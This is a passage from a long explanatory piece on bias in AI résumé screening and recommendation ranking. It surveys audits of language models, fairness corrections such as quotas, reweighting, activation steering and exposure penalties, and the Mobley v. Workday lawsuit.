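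Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but this did not guarantee that the remaining words were neutral. Words that would not look suspicious individually can together indicate gender. If ten ordinary words are each 1.2 times as common on men's résumés as on women's, and they occur independently, all ten appear together about six times as often on men's résumés as on women's.

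Besides showing gender bias, the models often recommended unqualified people, with almost random results, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's report is good evidence of how a model can pick up gender from wording. It gives no error rates or count of the women who lost out, so it doesn't show how much harm this model did.

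### The same résumé under different names

Employers can now score résumés with general-purpose language models, which are not trained on one company's past applicants. Wilson and Caliskan (*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, 2024) tested three models that turn text into embeddings and score a résumé by how close its embedding is to the job description's. They combined 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations with 120 first names. For each model and occupation, they took the top-scoring 10% of résumés and checked whether one group appeared more often than another.

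White-associated names were significantly ahead in 85% of these tests and Black-associated names in 9%. Men's names were ahead in 52% and women's in 11%. White men's names were ahead of Black men's in every test.

These percentages show how often the researchers detected a gap, not how large it was. The result for race also depended on which names they chose. In the main tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as common in ordinary text as the Black men's names, in line with the groups' shares of the US population. When the White names were as rare as the Black names, Black names were ahead in 52% of tests and White names in 22%. The main result may therefore reflect the familiarity of the names more than race itself, although an applicant with an unfamiliar name is at a disadvantage in both cases.

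Chat models show a different pattern. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 of them whether to call applicants back for real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White, and all but one also judged pairs that differed by gender. The table shows some of the gaps in callback rates, in percentage points.

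| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | White names ahead by 2.12 | Men ahead by 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | Women ahead by 5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black names ahead by 1.04 | Women ahead by 2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black names ahead by 0.67 | Women ahead by 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No clear gap | No clear gap |

For comparison, a field experiment at 108 large American firms found White names ahead by 1.6 points. Even GPT-3.5 gave the same answer for both names in 94% of pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and the largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points. However, the evidence that the bias reversed between generations is thin, because only one of the models dates from before 2024.

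Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found slight preferences for women and non-White candidates. They suspect these preferences come from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct bias. If so, the developers overcorrected. Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

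Not every audit fits this account. In an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, summarised on VoxDev, leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of gender bias may depend on the task and on gendered language in the job description. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models lowered a résumé's score when it carried any name, and others raised it. An employer that anonymises only some résumés could therefore create a new scoring gap.

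The amount of context also affects bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that models told not to discriminate showed little bias in simple tests. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. The models' explanations sounded neutral, so reading them would not have revealed the bias.

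### Errors larger than the name effect

An average gap of zero can hide large differences between individuals. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models on résumés for 14 jobs in India. They found no significant difference in average scores between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. But GPT-OSS-120B, which had given one IT résumé 85 out of 100 under both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy", gave it 55 under the first name and 78 under the second once two required qualifications were removed. Only Nadar belongs to the disadvantaged group, but the researchers also found gaps in the opposite direction. They chose these cases after the test, which makes them better evidence of unstable scoring than of caste bias.

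The order of presentation had a clearer effect. When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one significantly more often if it came second, and two chose it less than half the time if it came first. The researchers also removed required qualifications and asked the models about each one. MiniMax-M3 noticed only 26% of the removals, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro noticed 87%. As with Amazon's models, removing the bias would not be enough to make such scores a good measure of merit.

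A recruiter who checks the recommendations may not catch these errors. The University of Washington reports an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with and without recommendations from simulated AI systems. They showed little racial bias without the recommendations, but mirrored the recommendations' bias when they had them.

### A bias factor and a reserved place

If a bias always runs in the same direction, an organisation may be able to counteract it without correcting anyone's score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study a committee that judges one group's potential correctly and divides the other group's by a factor β, which is greater than 1:

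perceived score = true score / β

For example, two men have true scores of 10 and 8, two women have 9 and 7, and β is 1.5. The committee sees the women as a 6 and a 4.7, so it invites the two men to interview, whose true scores total 18. If it has to reserve one of the two places for a woman, it invites the man with 10 and the woman with 9, for a total of 19. The committee still underrates her, but it picks the better of the two women because dividing both their scores by β doesn't change their order.

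The reserved place helps if β is larger than the perceived score of the man who loses his place divided by that of the woman who gets it, which here is 8 / 6 = 1.33. With the same perceived scores but a β of only 1.2, her true score would have been 7.2, and reserving a place would have lowered the total from 18 to 17.2.

An organisation normally adopts such a rule before it sees any applicants. The American National Football League did so in 2002 with its Rooney Rule, which requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. The average effect then depends on the bias factor, the relative size of the groups, the number of finalists and the way potential is distributed. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that both groups have the same distribution, a power law in which a few people far exceed the rest:

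chance that an applicant's potential is at least *t* = 1 / *t*^(1 + δ)

A smaller δ means more extreme stars. With δ = 1, a quarter of applicants have a potential of at least 2, and 1% have at least 10. For two finalists from a large pool, their formula then gives these results:

- If as many women as men apply, reserving a place raises average quality when β is above about 1.85.
- If half as many women apply, β has to be above about 2.9.
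- If a quarter as many women apply, or fewer, the reserved place lowers average quality however large β is.

The last result is easiest to see when the committee ranks every man above every woman. With δ = 1, the second-best man has on average half the potential of the best man. If there are a quarter as many women as men, the best woman also has half on average, so replacing the second-best man with her gains nothing. With δ = 0.1, the best applicants stand out much more, and the break-even point falls to about seven women for every hundred men. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it still helps with one more.

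### Estimating the factor from past hires

The same model can estimate β from a hiring record. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply each year, and four of the last 20 people hired were women. The model gives a β of 2 if δ = 1, but 2.5 if δ = 0.5 and 1.4 if δ = 3. An employer that doesn't know how potential is distributed can't tell which β is right. The estimate also assumes that the groups are equally good, so any real difference between them would count as bias.

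The quality of the women an employer hired can be a misleading measure of its bias. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that a more prejudiced employer can hire weaker minority candidates on average, even though it demands more of them. In their example, two university departments each choose between one minority and one majority candidate every year, and every candidate's potential is 1, 5, 9 or 13 with equal probability. The first department hires the minority candidate only if her potential is more than twice the majority candidate's, and the second only if it is more than three times as high. The minority candidates they hire have an average potential of 10 at the first department and 9 at the second.

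### From two finalists to a full ranking

Celis and colleagues extend the bias-factor model to full rankings. They require a minimum number of people from the affected group in every top *k*, similar to the floors at LinkedIn. They prove that for any set of true scores, some set of minimums restores the best ranking exactly. With the four applicants above, requiring at least one woman in the top two and at least two in the top four gives the correct order of 10, 9, 8, 7.

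Choosing the exact minimums generally requires knowing the true scores. But if both groups' scores come from the same distribution, the average number of women in the correct top *k* is *k* times their share of the applicants. For long lists and uniformly distributed scores, Celis and colleagues prove that minimums in this proportion produce a ranking close to the best one whatever the bias factor β, so the employer doesn't need to estimate it.

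One study tested minimum quotas for women using scores from the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which it treated as true. In simulations that ranked 100 of 1,000 applicants, it cut the women's scores to a half or a quarter to simulate bias. Requiring a minimum share of women in the ranking, up to their share of the applicants, improved the ranking, even though the groups' real scores differed somewhat, averaging 31 for men and 21 for women.

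In another simulation, Celis and colleagues assumed that the exam understates women's ability, and raised the women's scores until the averages matched. Reserving between 11% and 19.4% of the 10,000 places for women improved the average quality of those admitted, but reserving a proportional share, about 25%, would have lowered it. This is probably because the men's scores were more spread out, which put more men at the top. Equal averages are therefore not enough to justify proportional minimums in a highly selective competition.

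People can also belong to more than one affected group. Celis and colleagues multiply the bias factors for such people. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) proves that when biases multiply, separate minimums for each group can fall short of the best selection. Minimums for intersectional groups, such as Black women, can achieve it. But real biases may not multiply. Wilson and Caliskan's overall results favoured White names and men's names, so multiplying the two biases would put Black women's names last, but they were ahead of Black men's names in 67% of tests and behind in 15%.

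### What each correction requires

Minimums compensate for biased scores without changing them. Four other methods try to produce better scores, and each requires different knowledge.

| Method | What it changes | What the employer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | The affected group's scores | The direction and size of the bias, for this model and this job |
| Causal adjustment | The part of each score that depends on group membership | How group membership affects the score, and which of those effects are unfair |
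| Relabelling or reweighting | The past decisions used for training | What the hiring rates, or the individual decisions, should have been |
| Fine-tuning or editing a language model | How the model processes a résumé | Which cues reveal the group, and which scores should be equal |

**Rescaling** is the simplest correction. Multiplying the two women's perceived scores by 1.5 restores their true scores. If the employer guesses 1.2, the better woman gets 7.2 and still ranks below both men. If it guesses 2, the women get 12 and 9.3, and each ranks above a better man. The audits suggest that no standard factor exists. A correction in favour of women that suited GPT-3.5 would have widened the gap for Claude 3 Haiku.

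An employer could correct for bias that comes from names alone, without estimating a factor, by scoring each résumé under several names and averaging the scores. This would leave other clues in place, such as word choice. Wilson and Caliskan cite research that found women's résumés were more likely to contain words like "cared" or "volunteered", while men's were more likely to contain words like "repaired" or "competed". These differences correlated with hiring outcomes.

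**Causal adjustment** estimates the score an applicant would have received if she had belonged to the other group. For example, women might score 11 points lower than men on average. Of that gap, 5 points might come from prejudice in past ratings and the other 6 from women having three fewer years of experience on average, at 2 points a year. An employer that considers experience a fair criterion will add 5 points to each woman's score. If the women have less experience because employers used to turn them away, there is a case for adding all 11.

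The data can't show which of these is right. They may not even establish the 5 and the 6, because an unrecorded difference between the applicants could explain part of the gap. The employer needs a defensible account of how the gap arose before it can calculate anything.

**Reweighting** keeps the past decisions but changes how much each one counts in training. Suppose an employer hired 40 of 80 men and 4 of 20 women, or 44% of all applicants. To make both hiring rates 44%, it can give each hired woman a weight of 2.2, each rejected woman 0.7, each hired man 0.88 and each rejected man 1.12. In the reweighted data, a word that merely indicates gender no longer predicts who gets hired. This could have helped Amazon more than deleting terms one at a time, because nobody has to list the words in advance.

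However, reweighting assumes that the two hiring rates should have been equal, and it can't identify the qualified women the employer rejected. It makes the four hired women count for more, so the model learns to score similar women higher. If the old recruiters accepted only women with elite degrees, the new model will tend to do the same.

**Relabelling** changes the decisions themselves. Here it would mark about five rejected women as hired and about five hired men as rejected. Choosing the right people to relabel requires better evidence of merit than the biased decisions, and an employer with such evidence might do better to train the model on it directly.

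**Fine-tuning** continues a language model's training on chosen examples. An employer could use pairs of résumés that differ only in the name and train the model to give both the same score. The employer doesn't need to estimate the bias first, but the training covers only the cues in the pairs. If post-training did cause the preferences for women and Black candidates in the recent audits, then training can also push a model past neutral.

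### Editing race and gender inside a model

Karvonen and Marks tried a more direct method, which changes a model's internal calculations while it reads a résumé. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The method works in three steps:

1. The researchers run the model on invented texts about people of two groups, such as Black and White, and average the activations for each group.
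2. They subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, the difference gives a direction along which the model represents race.
3. When the model reads a real résumé, they move its activations along this direction to the midpoint between the two groups, so that they no longer lean towards either.

They do the same for gender. In the realistic tests, this reduced the differences in interview rates to under 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all. It also worked when the name was missing and an alumni group at a historically Black college suggested the applicant's race. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

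The employer needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models online don't normally provide. It also has to decide in advance which groups to protect and collect example texts for each. The method only makes the model treat similar résumés alike. If women have fewer impressive jobs on their résumés because employers excluded them, their scores will still be lower.

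### When scores are less certain for one group

All of these methods assume that one group's scores are too low. They don't address the case of the employer that interviewed nobody from the group it had rarely hired, where that group's scores were right on average but less certain. In *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, Rastogi and Joachims give the example of a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The model has a lot of information about the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 0.9 probability of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 0.01 probability. It has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives each of them a 0.1 probability.

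On average, 990 majority applicants and 200 minority applicants are qualified. If staff read the files in order of probability, they will fill all 500 places before they open any minority applicant's file.

Rastogi and Joachims take a lottery as their standard of fairness. Reading files at random would find the same fraction of the qualified applicants in each group, but it would waste a lot of time. Their criterion keeps the equal fractions and drops the randomness. For every *k*, it requires:

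expected qualified applicants from group A in the top *k* / expected qualified applicants in all of group A = the same ratio for group B

The expected number of qualified applicants is the sum of each applicant's probability of being qualified. The table shows roughly how each reading order would affect the college.

| Reading order | Files read to fill 500 places | Qualified majority applicants admitted | Qualified minority applicants admitted |
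|---|---|---|---|
| By probability | 560 | 51% | 0% |
| In proportion to group size | 650 | 49% | 5% |
| Equal fractions of the qualified | 1,300 | 42% | 42% |
| Random | 5,000 | 42% | 42% |

A proportional rule, like the one LinkedIn uses, hardly helps the minority here. It shows staff minority files in proportion to the group's size, but only one in ten of those files belongs to a qualified applicant. The criterion gives both groups the same chances as a lottery would, with about a quarter of the reading a lottery requires. It still takes more than twice as much work as sorting by probability.

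The algorithm sorts each group by probability and merges the two lists. At each place, it takes the next applicant from whichever group keeps the two fractions closest. For the employer with ten familiar applicants, five at 0.9 and five at 0.1, and ten unfamiliar ones at 0.5, the first five places go to three unfamiliar applicants and two familiar ones. The employer can expect 3.3 good applicants among those five, compared with 4.5 if all twenty were sorted together by probability. This is a substantial loss when it can interview so few people.

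Rastogi and Joachims ran simulations with about 30 candidates per group and very unequal uncertainty. The gap between the two fractions, summed over all positions, was 1.1 with their method, 9.2 with equal exposure, 11.1 with proportional representation and 15.4 with sorting. Their method kept 86% of sorting's advantage over a random order in finding relevant candidates. It also kept the gap close to zero on American census data, where a model predicted which people earned more than $50,000.

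The method requires probabilities that are accurate on average within each group, but the ranking would stay the same if prejudice in the training data lowered all of a group's probabilities by the same percentage, because the group's total would fall by that percentage too. Reading more files from the unfamiliar group also gives the employer data it lacked, which can make the next model more certain about that group.

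Rastogi and Joachims also assume that reviewers will recognise qualified applicants from any group. Prejudiced reviewers would undo part of the benefit, much as employers' preferences did in the TaskRabbit experiment.

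## Ranking models trained to serve providers as well as users

Correcting résumé scores requires an estimate of the bias, and re-ranking requires a group label for the items in the list. The remaining option is to change the system's objective, for example by adding a penalty for unfairness during training. With this penalty, engineers need group labels for only some training examples, and the finished model ranks items in the usual way.

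### Pairwise fairness at Google

In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) tried this on a large, unnamed Google recommender. Once the system has retrieved items, a neural network ranks them by predicting whether the user will click and how much she will engage afterwards, such as by spending time on the item or buying it. The researchers suspected that the network under-ranked an unnamed sensitive group that made up about 0.2% of all items. They couldn't use re-ranking because they knew group membership for only a small share of items.

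Pairwise accuracy is how often the model ranks a clicked item above a relevant unclicked one. Pairwise fairness requires this rate to be the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to, among clicked items with the same level of engagement after the click. This condition keeps clickbait from counting as much as items that users valued.

Clicks in ordinary logs reflect position bias as well as users' preferences. For a small percentage of requests, the researchers therefore put two randomly chosen relevant items in second and third place, in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked.

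An overall average can hide a systematic disadvantage. Suppose a music service ranks three songs by men above three by women, and the listener plays the highest-ranked song by a woman. Another listener's list runs man, man, woman, man, woman, woman, and she plays the third man's song. Each played song outranks two of the other five, so pairwise accuracy is 40% in both cases. But the man's song outranks two of the three women's songs, while the woman's song outranks none of the men's. Beutel and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for pairs within a group and pairs across groups.

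Accurate predictions do not guarantee pairwise fairness. Suppose listeners play 10% of men's songs and 8% of women's, and a model scores every song at its group's average. These scores meet LinkedIn's standard of predictive parity, since a score of 0.08 means an 8% chance of a play. Yet every man's song ranks above every woman's, so the model orders a mixed pair correctly only when the listener prefers the man's song.

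### The penalty and the live results

To train a fairer model, the researchers added a term to the usual training loss:

training loss = prediction error + | correlation between margin and group |

The margin is the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's score, and the group is the clicked item's group. The researchers calculate the correlation over mixed pairs from the random experiment, balanced so that each group supplies about half of the clicked items.

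For example, suppose the user clicked on a man's song in two of four mixed pairs, with margins of 0.3 and 0.1. In the other two, the user clicked on a woman's song, and the margins are 0.1 and −0.1, so the model ranked one of those pairs wrong. The correlation between the margins and the gender of the clicked artist has an absolute value of 0.71, which training adds to the loss. If the model raised both margins for women's songs by 0.2, the correlation would fall to zero. The penalty compares average margins rather than the share of pairs ranked correctly, so it doesn't guarantee pairwise fairness. Beutel and colleagues chose it because it worked well in practice and was easy to add to an existing model.

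The model was trained on half of the random pairs and evaluated on the other half. The table shows how much higher pairwise accuracy was for other items than for the sensitive group.

| Pairs compared | Original model | Model trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Pairs within a group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Pairs across groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

Google did not publish the accuracy figures themselves. But if the original model had ranked preferred items from the sensitive group first in 60% of mixed pairs, a 35.6% gap would mean that it ranked other preferred items first in 81%. The penalty nearly closed this gap, partly by lowering accuracy for the other items. The penalty did not apply to pairs within a group, where the gap stayed about the same. That gap arose partly because the small group's items were very similar to one another, and it disappeared when the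 researchers left out the most similar pairs.

Overall engagement did not change in most of the live experiments. This is encouraging because the result comes from real users, but a group that makes up 0.2% of items could hardly have changed the total much. The same penalty might harm users more if it were applied for a group that makes up a quarter or half of the items.

The new model also ranked the sensitive group's items above others considerably more often than users preferred them. To see why, suppose users prefer the man's song in 70% of mixed pairs, and the model knows only the singer's gender. Putting the man first every time gets 70% of pairs right, but is always wrong for listeners who wanted the woman. The only fair policy is to put each gender first half the time, which gets 50% right. A model that predicted each listener's choice perfectly would also be fair, even though it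 put the man first in 70% of pairs. The loss of accuracy for users therefore comes from poor predictions, and should shrink as the model gets better at predicting what each listener wants.

Beutel and colleagues treat clicks as users' true preferences. Their measure is still fairly robust to prejudice that affects all women equally. If a random fifth of the listeners who would have clicked on a woman's song click on nothing instead, the experiment records fewer pairs in which a woman's song got the click, but they are still a representative sample. Uneven prejudice does more damage. If nobody clicks on women's heavy metal songs, these songs never count as preferred items, and the model can leave them at the bottom without penalty. The method also inherits any bias in retrieval, since it only compares retrieved items.

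### DELTR's penalty on exposure

DELTR, short for "Disparate Exposure in Learning to Rank", penalises unequal exposure instead of errors about preferences. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018), in *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, train a model on lists that people have already put in order. To make exposure something that training can adjust smoothly, they convert the model's scores into chances of coming first:

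chance that item *i* comes first = exp(score(*i*)) / sum over all items of exp(score)

A group's exposure is the average of its members' chances. The training loss is then:

loss = L + γ × max(0, exposure of the other group − exposure of the protected group)²

L measures how far the predicted chances are from those implied by the training lists, and γ sets the weight given to fairness. The penalty applies only when the protected group gets less exposure than the other group. *FairSearch* (2019), which describes a search tool that includes both DELTR and FA\*IR, notes that DELTR otherwise behaves like a standard ranking model. The penalty therefore can't raise the protected group's exposure above the other group's.

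Converting scores to chances of coming first can understate the gap in exposure between groups. For the six applicants for the software engineering post, with scores from 0.80 down to 0.75, the women's average chance of coming first is 0.164 and the men's is 0.169. The women's chance is only 3% lower, but sorting by these scores gives them 45% less exposure. Squaring the difference in chances leaves a penalty of 0.000025. The chances are even smaller in lists of hundreds of people, which helps to explain why the researchers used values of γ between 3,000 and 50 million. DELTR is therefore better suited to large differences in scores than to the tiny ones that position bias magnifies.

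The researchers tested it on three datasets:

- **Expert search.** The model had to find experts on a topic from nearly 200,000 emails sent to mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium. Women were 10.5% of the 1,092 authors. The researchers added the bias themselves, by placing male experts above female experts in the training lists and male non-experts above female non-experts.
- **Engineering students.** The model ranked students at one university by their predicted first-year grades, using school grades and admission tests. There were about 675 students a year for five years.
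- **Law students.** The task was the same, with a 10% sample of 21,792 American students.

The table compares an ordinary model that used the group label, a model trained without the label, and DELTR.

| Protected group | Ordinary model with the label | Model without the label | DELTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, expert search | Put all women at the bottom, even experts | Most relevant, with nearly equal exposure | Came close to the model without the label |
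| Women, engineering | Ranked women lower than their grades justified | Slightly less relevant, much more exposure for women | Came near equal exposure, at some cost in relevance |
| Public-school students, engineering | Among the best on relevance and exposure | Among the worst on both | Same as the ordinary model |
| Women, law | Turned a small difference in results into a large one in exposure | Marginally less relevant | About as relevant as the model without the label |
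| Black students, law | Put all Black students at the bottom | Most relevant | More exposure, with a loss of relevance |

Leaving out gender worked for expert search because the bias the researchers had added depended on gender alone, but leaving out the type of school hurt public-school students because they went on to get better university grades than private-school students with the same test scores. A model needs to know the type of school to adjust for that difference. An operator who doesn't know what kind of bias the data contains can't tell whether leaving such information out is safer, but DELTR did reasonably well in all five cases.

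DELTR generally lost less relevance than FA\*IR for a similar gain in exposure. Zehlike and colleagues also tried using FA\*IR to reorder the training lists before training an ordinary model on them. A low target changed nothing, but with a high one the model learned to put women at the top because they were women, and relevance fell sharply.

### Maximising what providers gain

Both penalties compare groups, whereas a welfare objective adds up or multiplies each individual provider's gains. An operator can apply such an objective to the scores of a model that has already been trained.

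Suppose a page has one slot and two providers. Users click on the first provider's item 60% of the time when they see it and on the second's 50%. If the site shows the first item a share *p* of the time, then:

total clicks per view = 0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.1*p*

This is highest when *p* = 1, so a site that maximises clicks always shows the first item, and the second provider gets nothing. Saito and Joachims would maximise the product of the two providers' expected clicks:

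product = 0.6*p* × 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.30 × *p*(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* = 0.5, so each item gets the slot half the time. Total clicks per view fall from 0.60 to 0.55, or 8%.

If prejudice lowers the second provider's recorded click rate from 0.5 to 0.3, the product becomes 0.18 × *p*(1 − *p*), which is smaller for every *p* but still highest at 0.5. Like the prejudice that halved all of Bea's scores, this only introduces a constant factor, which doesn't change the best arrangement, however many users and slots there are.

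Saito and Joachims also offer a version that gives more weight to users' interests. Before multiplying the providers' clicks together, it raises each provider's clicks to an exponent equal to that provider's total relevance to the power α. With α = 0 every exponent is 1, which gives the plain product, and larger values favour providers with higher total relevance. In the one-slot example, each provider's share of the slot is proportional to its relevance to the power α, so this version no longer protects against a constant bias when α is above 0.

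| Objective | Second provider's share, recorded rate 0.5 | Second provider's share, recorded rate 0.3 | Total clicks per 100 views, if the rate is really 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total clicks | 0% | 0% | 60.0 |
| Weighted product, α = 2 | 41% | 20% | 55.9 |
| Weighted product, α = 1 | 45% | 33% | 55.5 |
| Plain product | 50% | 50% | 55.0 |

With α = 1, the shares are the same as under proportional exposure. Moving from the plain product to α = 1 gives users an extra half a click per 100 views, but subjects the second provider to the full effect of the prejudice.

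Even the plain product leaves several biases in place. It can't correct prejudice that is stronger among some users than others, as with the bank that undervalued Bea. It also can't make prejudiced users click. If 30% of users who see the second item click on it, its provider gets half of the views but only a third of the clicks. The product also ignores real differences in quality, so the equal split would lose 49% of clicks if the second item's true click rate were 0.01.

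Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, include users in the same calculation:

welfare = (1 − λ) × sum over users of ψ(utility) + λ × sum over providers of ψ(exposure)

The setting λ determines how much providers count relative to users. The function ψ gives diminishing returns, so a gain counts for more if it goes to someone who has little. With a square root for ψ, raising a provider's exposure from 1 to 2 adds 0.41 to the total, while raising another's from 100 to 101 adds 0.05. With a logarithm, adding up the providers' terms is equivalent to multiplying their exposures, as in the plain product. Steeper curves emphasize the worst-off still more, and users and providers can have different curves.

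Do and colleagues assume that an earlier step has removed any bias from the estimates of what users like. They normally measure a provider's benefit by exposure alone, so any bias left in those estimates would enter their formula through users' utility.

### Income and providers' needs

Equal exposure can still lead to unequal numbers of hires, as seen on freelance marketplaces, and to unequal income, because a view is worth more at some times than at others.

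*Beyond Exposure* therefore defines income as exposure multiplied by what a unit of exposure is worth at that moment, and requires each item's accumulated income to be proportional to its relevance. Its algorithm, DIDRF, works somewhat like FairCo's controller. At each request, it raises the scores of items that have earned less than their proportional share, accounting for the items it has already placed higher in the same list.

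The researchers tested DIDRF on two standard search datasets, MQ2008 (784 queries) and MSLR-WEB30K (31,531 queries). Neither dataset includes income data, so they assigned each document an income pattern taken from real records of either 675 advertising campaigns or 50,000 products in an online shop. The table compares sorting by relevance with DIDRF at its fairest setting. The unfairness scores can be compared only within a dataset.

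| Dataset and income records | Relevance | Unfairness, sorted | Unfairness, DIDRF | Loss of ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQ2008, advertising | Known | 24.18 | 1.21 | 11.7% |
| MQ2008, advertising | Learned from clicks | 13.59 | 1.50 | 10.4% |
| MSLR-WEB30K, online shop | Known | 3.04 | 1.01 | 11.1% |
| MSLR-WEB30K, online shop | Learned from clicks | 2.86 | 1.35 | 12.2% |

Older algorithms also did well once the researchers adapted them to income. On MQ2008 with known relevance, the best of them reduced unfairness to 1.34 and lost 14% of ranking quality. DIDRF's advantage was clearer on MSLR-WEB30K, where the fairest older method lost 31% of ranking quality when relevance was known.

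Income fairness assumes that all providers want the same thing. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, point out that a new brand may mainly want people to see its products, while an established one cares more about sales. They give each provider its own value for a view and for a sale, and a target for its total gain:

gain = sum over its items of chance of being seen × (value of a view + chance of a sale if seen × value of a sale)

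A ranking is fair if every provider achieves the same proportion of its target. The EquityRank algorithm adjusts a trained model's relevance scores to bring providers closer to equal proportions.

EquityRank was tested on Amazon reviews of musical instruments and video games, Google reviews of businesses in Alaska, and beer reviews. The datasets had between 72 and 533 providers each. For musical instruments, unfairness was about 138,000 when sorting by relevance, 4,020 with FairCo aiming at fair exposure, 0.285 with FairCo aiming at providers' targets, and 0.101 with the best version of EquityRank. Almost all of the drop from 4,020 to 0.101 came from changing the target rather than the algorithm. For beer, a simple rule that always served the provider furthest behind its target was fairer than EquityRank.

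EquityRank was better than the other methods at giving providers the kind of benefit they valued. The correlation between how much a provider valued sales over views and how much of its gain came from sales was between 0.51 and 0.85, compared with at most 0.32 for the others. However, Tu and colleagues generated the providers' values and targets at random. The tests show that an algorithm can meet such needs when given them, but not what real providers need or whether they would report it honestly.

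### Do users pay for it?

One objection to all these objectives is that they make results worse for users to help providers. The measured losses for users range from none detectable at Google to 10 to 12% of ranking quality for DIDRF, and are far larger under some welfare settings.

How much users lose when a ranking protects providers depends on how similar users' tastes are. Saito and Joachims simulated 100 users and 50 items, with five visible places per user. When no item was generally more popular than the others, sorting, proportional exposure and the plain product served users almost equally well, because the system could show each item to the people who wanted it. When everyone tended to like the same items, protecting the other items with the product reduced users' utility more. But in that case sorting left 80% of providers with at least 10% fewer expected clicks than a random order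 would have given them, compared with 40% under proportional exposure and almost none under the product. The compromise with α = 1 reduced users' utility by at most about 4% compared with proportional exposure.

Helping the very worst-off can greatly reduce total utility. Do and colleagues used data on 13,000 Twitter users to recommend people who might follow each other, so everyone was both a user and a provider. At a setting that strongly favoured the worst-off, the combined utility of the bottom tenth rose from 120 to 280, but the total for everyone fell from 17,000 to 6,400, a loss of about 66 units for each unit the bottom tenth gained. Few operators would accept this, but milder settings reduce the total much less.

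Users also don't lose equally when a rule protects providers, and most of the loss may fall on those the system already serves badly. In Do and colleagues' tests with listening data from Last.fm, a steeper curve for users reduced inequality between them but lowered their total utility.

These simulations probably overstate how much fair exposure worsens results when relevance scores reflect prejudice. None of them included prejudice, so departing from the score order was bound to make results look worse. In the one-slot example, splitting the slot seems to reduce clicks by 8%. But if past prejudice had lowered the second item's recorded rate from 0.6 to 0.5, and today's users did not share that prejudice, the split would not reduce clicks at all. DELTR's expert search results show the same effect in a trained model. Because the researchers knew who the experts were, they could see that reducing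 the bias against women made the results more relevant.

### Who chooses the weights?

Another objection is that the new objectives make fairness depend on a number that somebody has to choose. Zehlike and colleagues set γ by comparing the typical sizes of the two parts of the loss, and say that a more systematic method is needed. Do and colleagues leave their settings to whoever runs the system. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) describes such settings as determining how much a ranking should redistribute utility to the worse-off, which is as much a political question as a technical one. The published formula for Google's penalty has no adjustable weight, but the engineers still chose which group to protect and which pairs to compare.

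Sorting by relevance is also a choice about how to weigh users against providers, since it gives providers' interests a weight of zero. Do and colleagues use a test to rule out rankings that are plainly worse than others. For users and providers separately, they add up the utility of the worst-off tenth, the worst-off fifth and so on, up to everyone. They reject a ranking if another does at least as well on all of these totals and better on some. A ranking that maximises their welfare formula always passes. Proportional exposure can fail, and they construct a case in which strictly enforcing it reduces users' utility by about a sixth. But a ranking that helps the worst-off a little and one that helps them a lot at everyone else's expense can both pass, so the test can't be used to choose between them.

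The plain product gives every provider equal weight, so the operator still has to decide who counts as one provider. Otherwise a provider could gain by registering under two names, much as a seller can gain from equal exposure by listing a disguised copy of an item.

Tu and colleagues suggest that the platform and its providers negotiate the targets. The platform could then ensure that disadvantaged providers earn a minimum, but it could also promise higher returns to merchants who pay larger promotional fees. A large brand can bargain for a high target, which a new singer or a freelancer cannot do, and EquityRank would treat the brand's target as a need just as it would theirs.

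## Mobley v. Workday and the law on adjusting rankings by group

Unlike a large brand, a job applicant can't bargain with a platform over her place in a ranking, but she may be able to sue. The main American test of this is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether its tools discriminate, and the company denies that they do.

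### What the applicants allege

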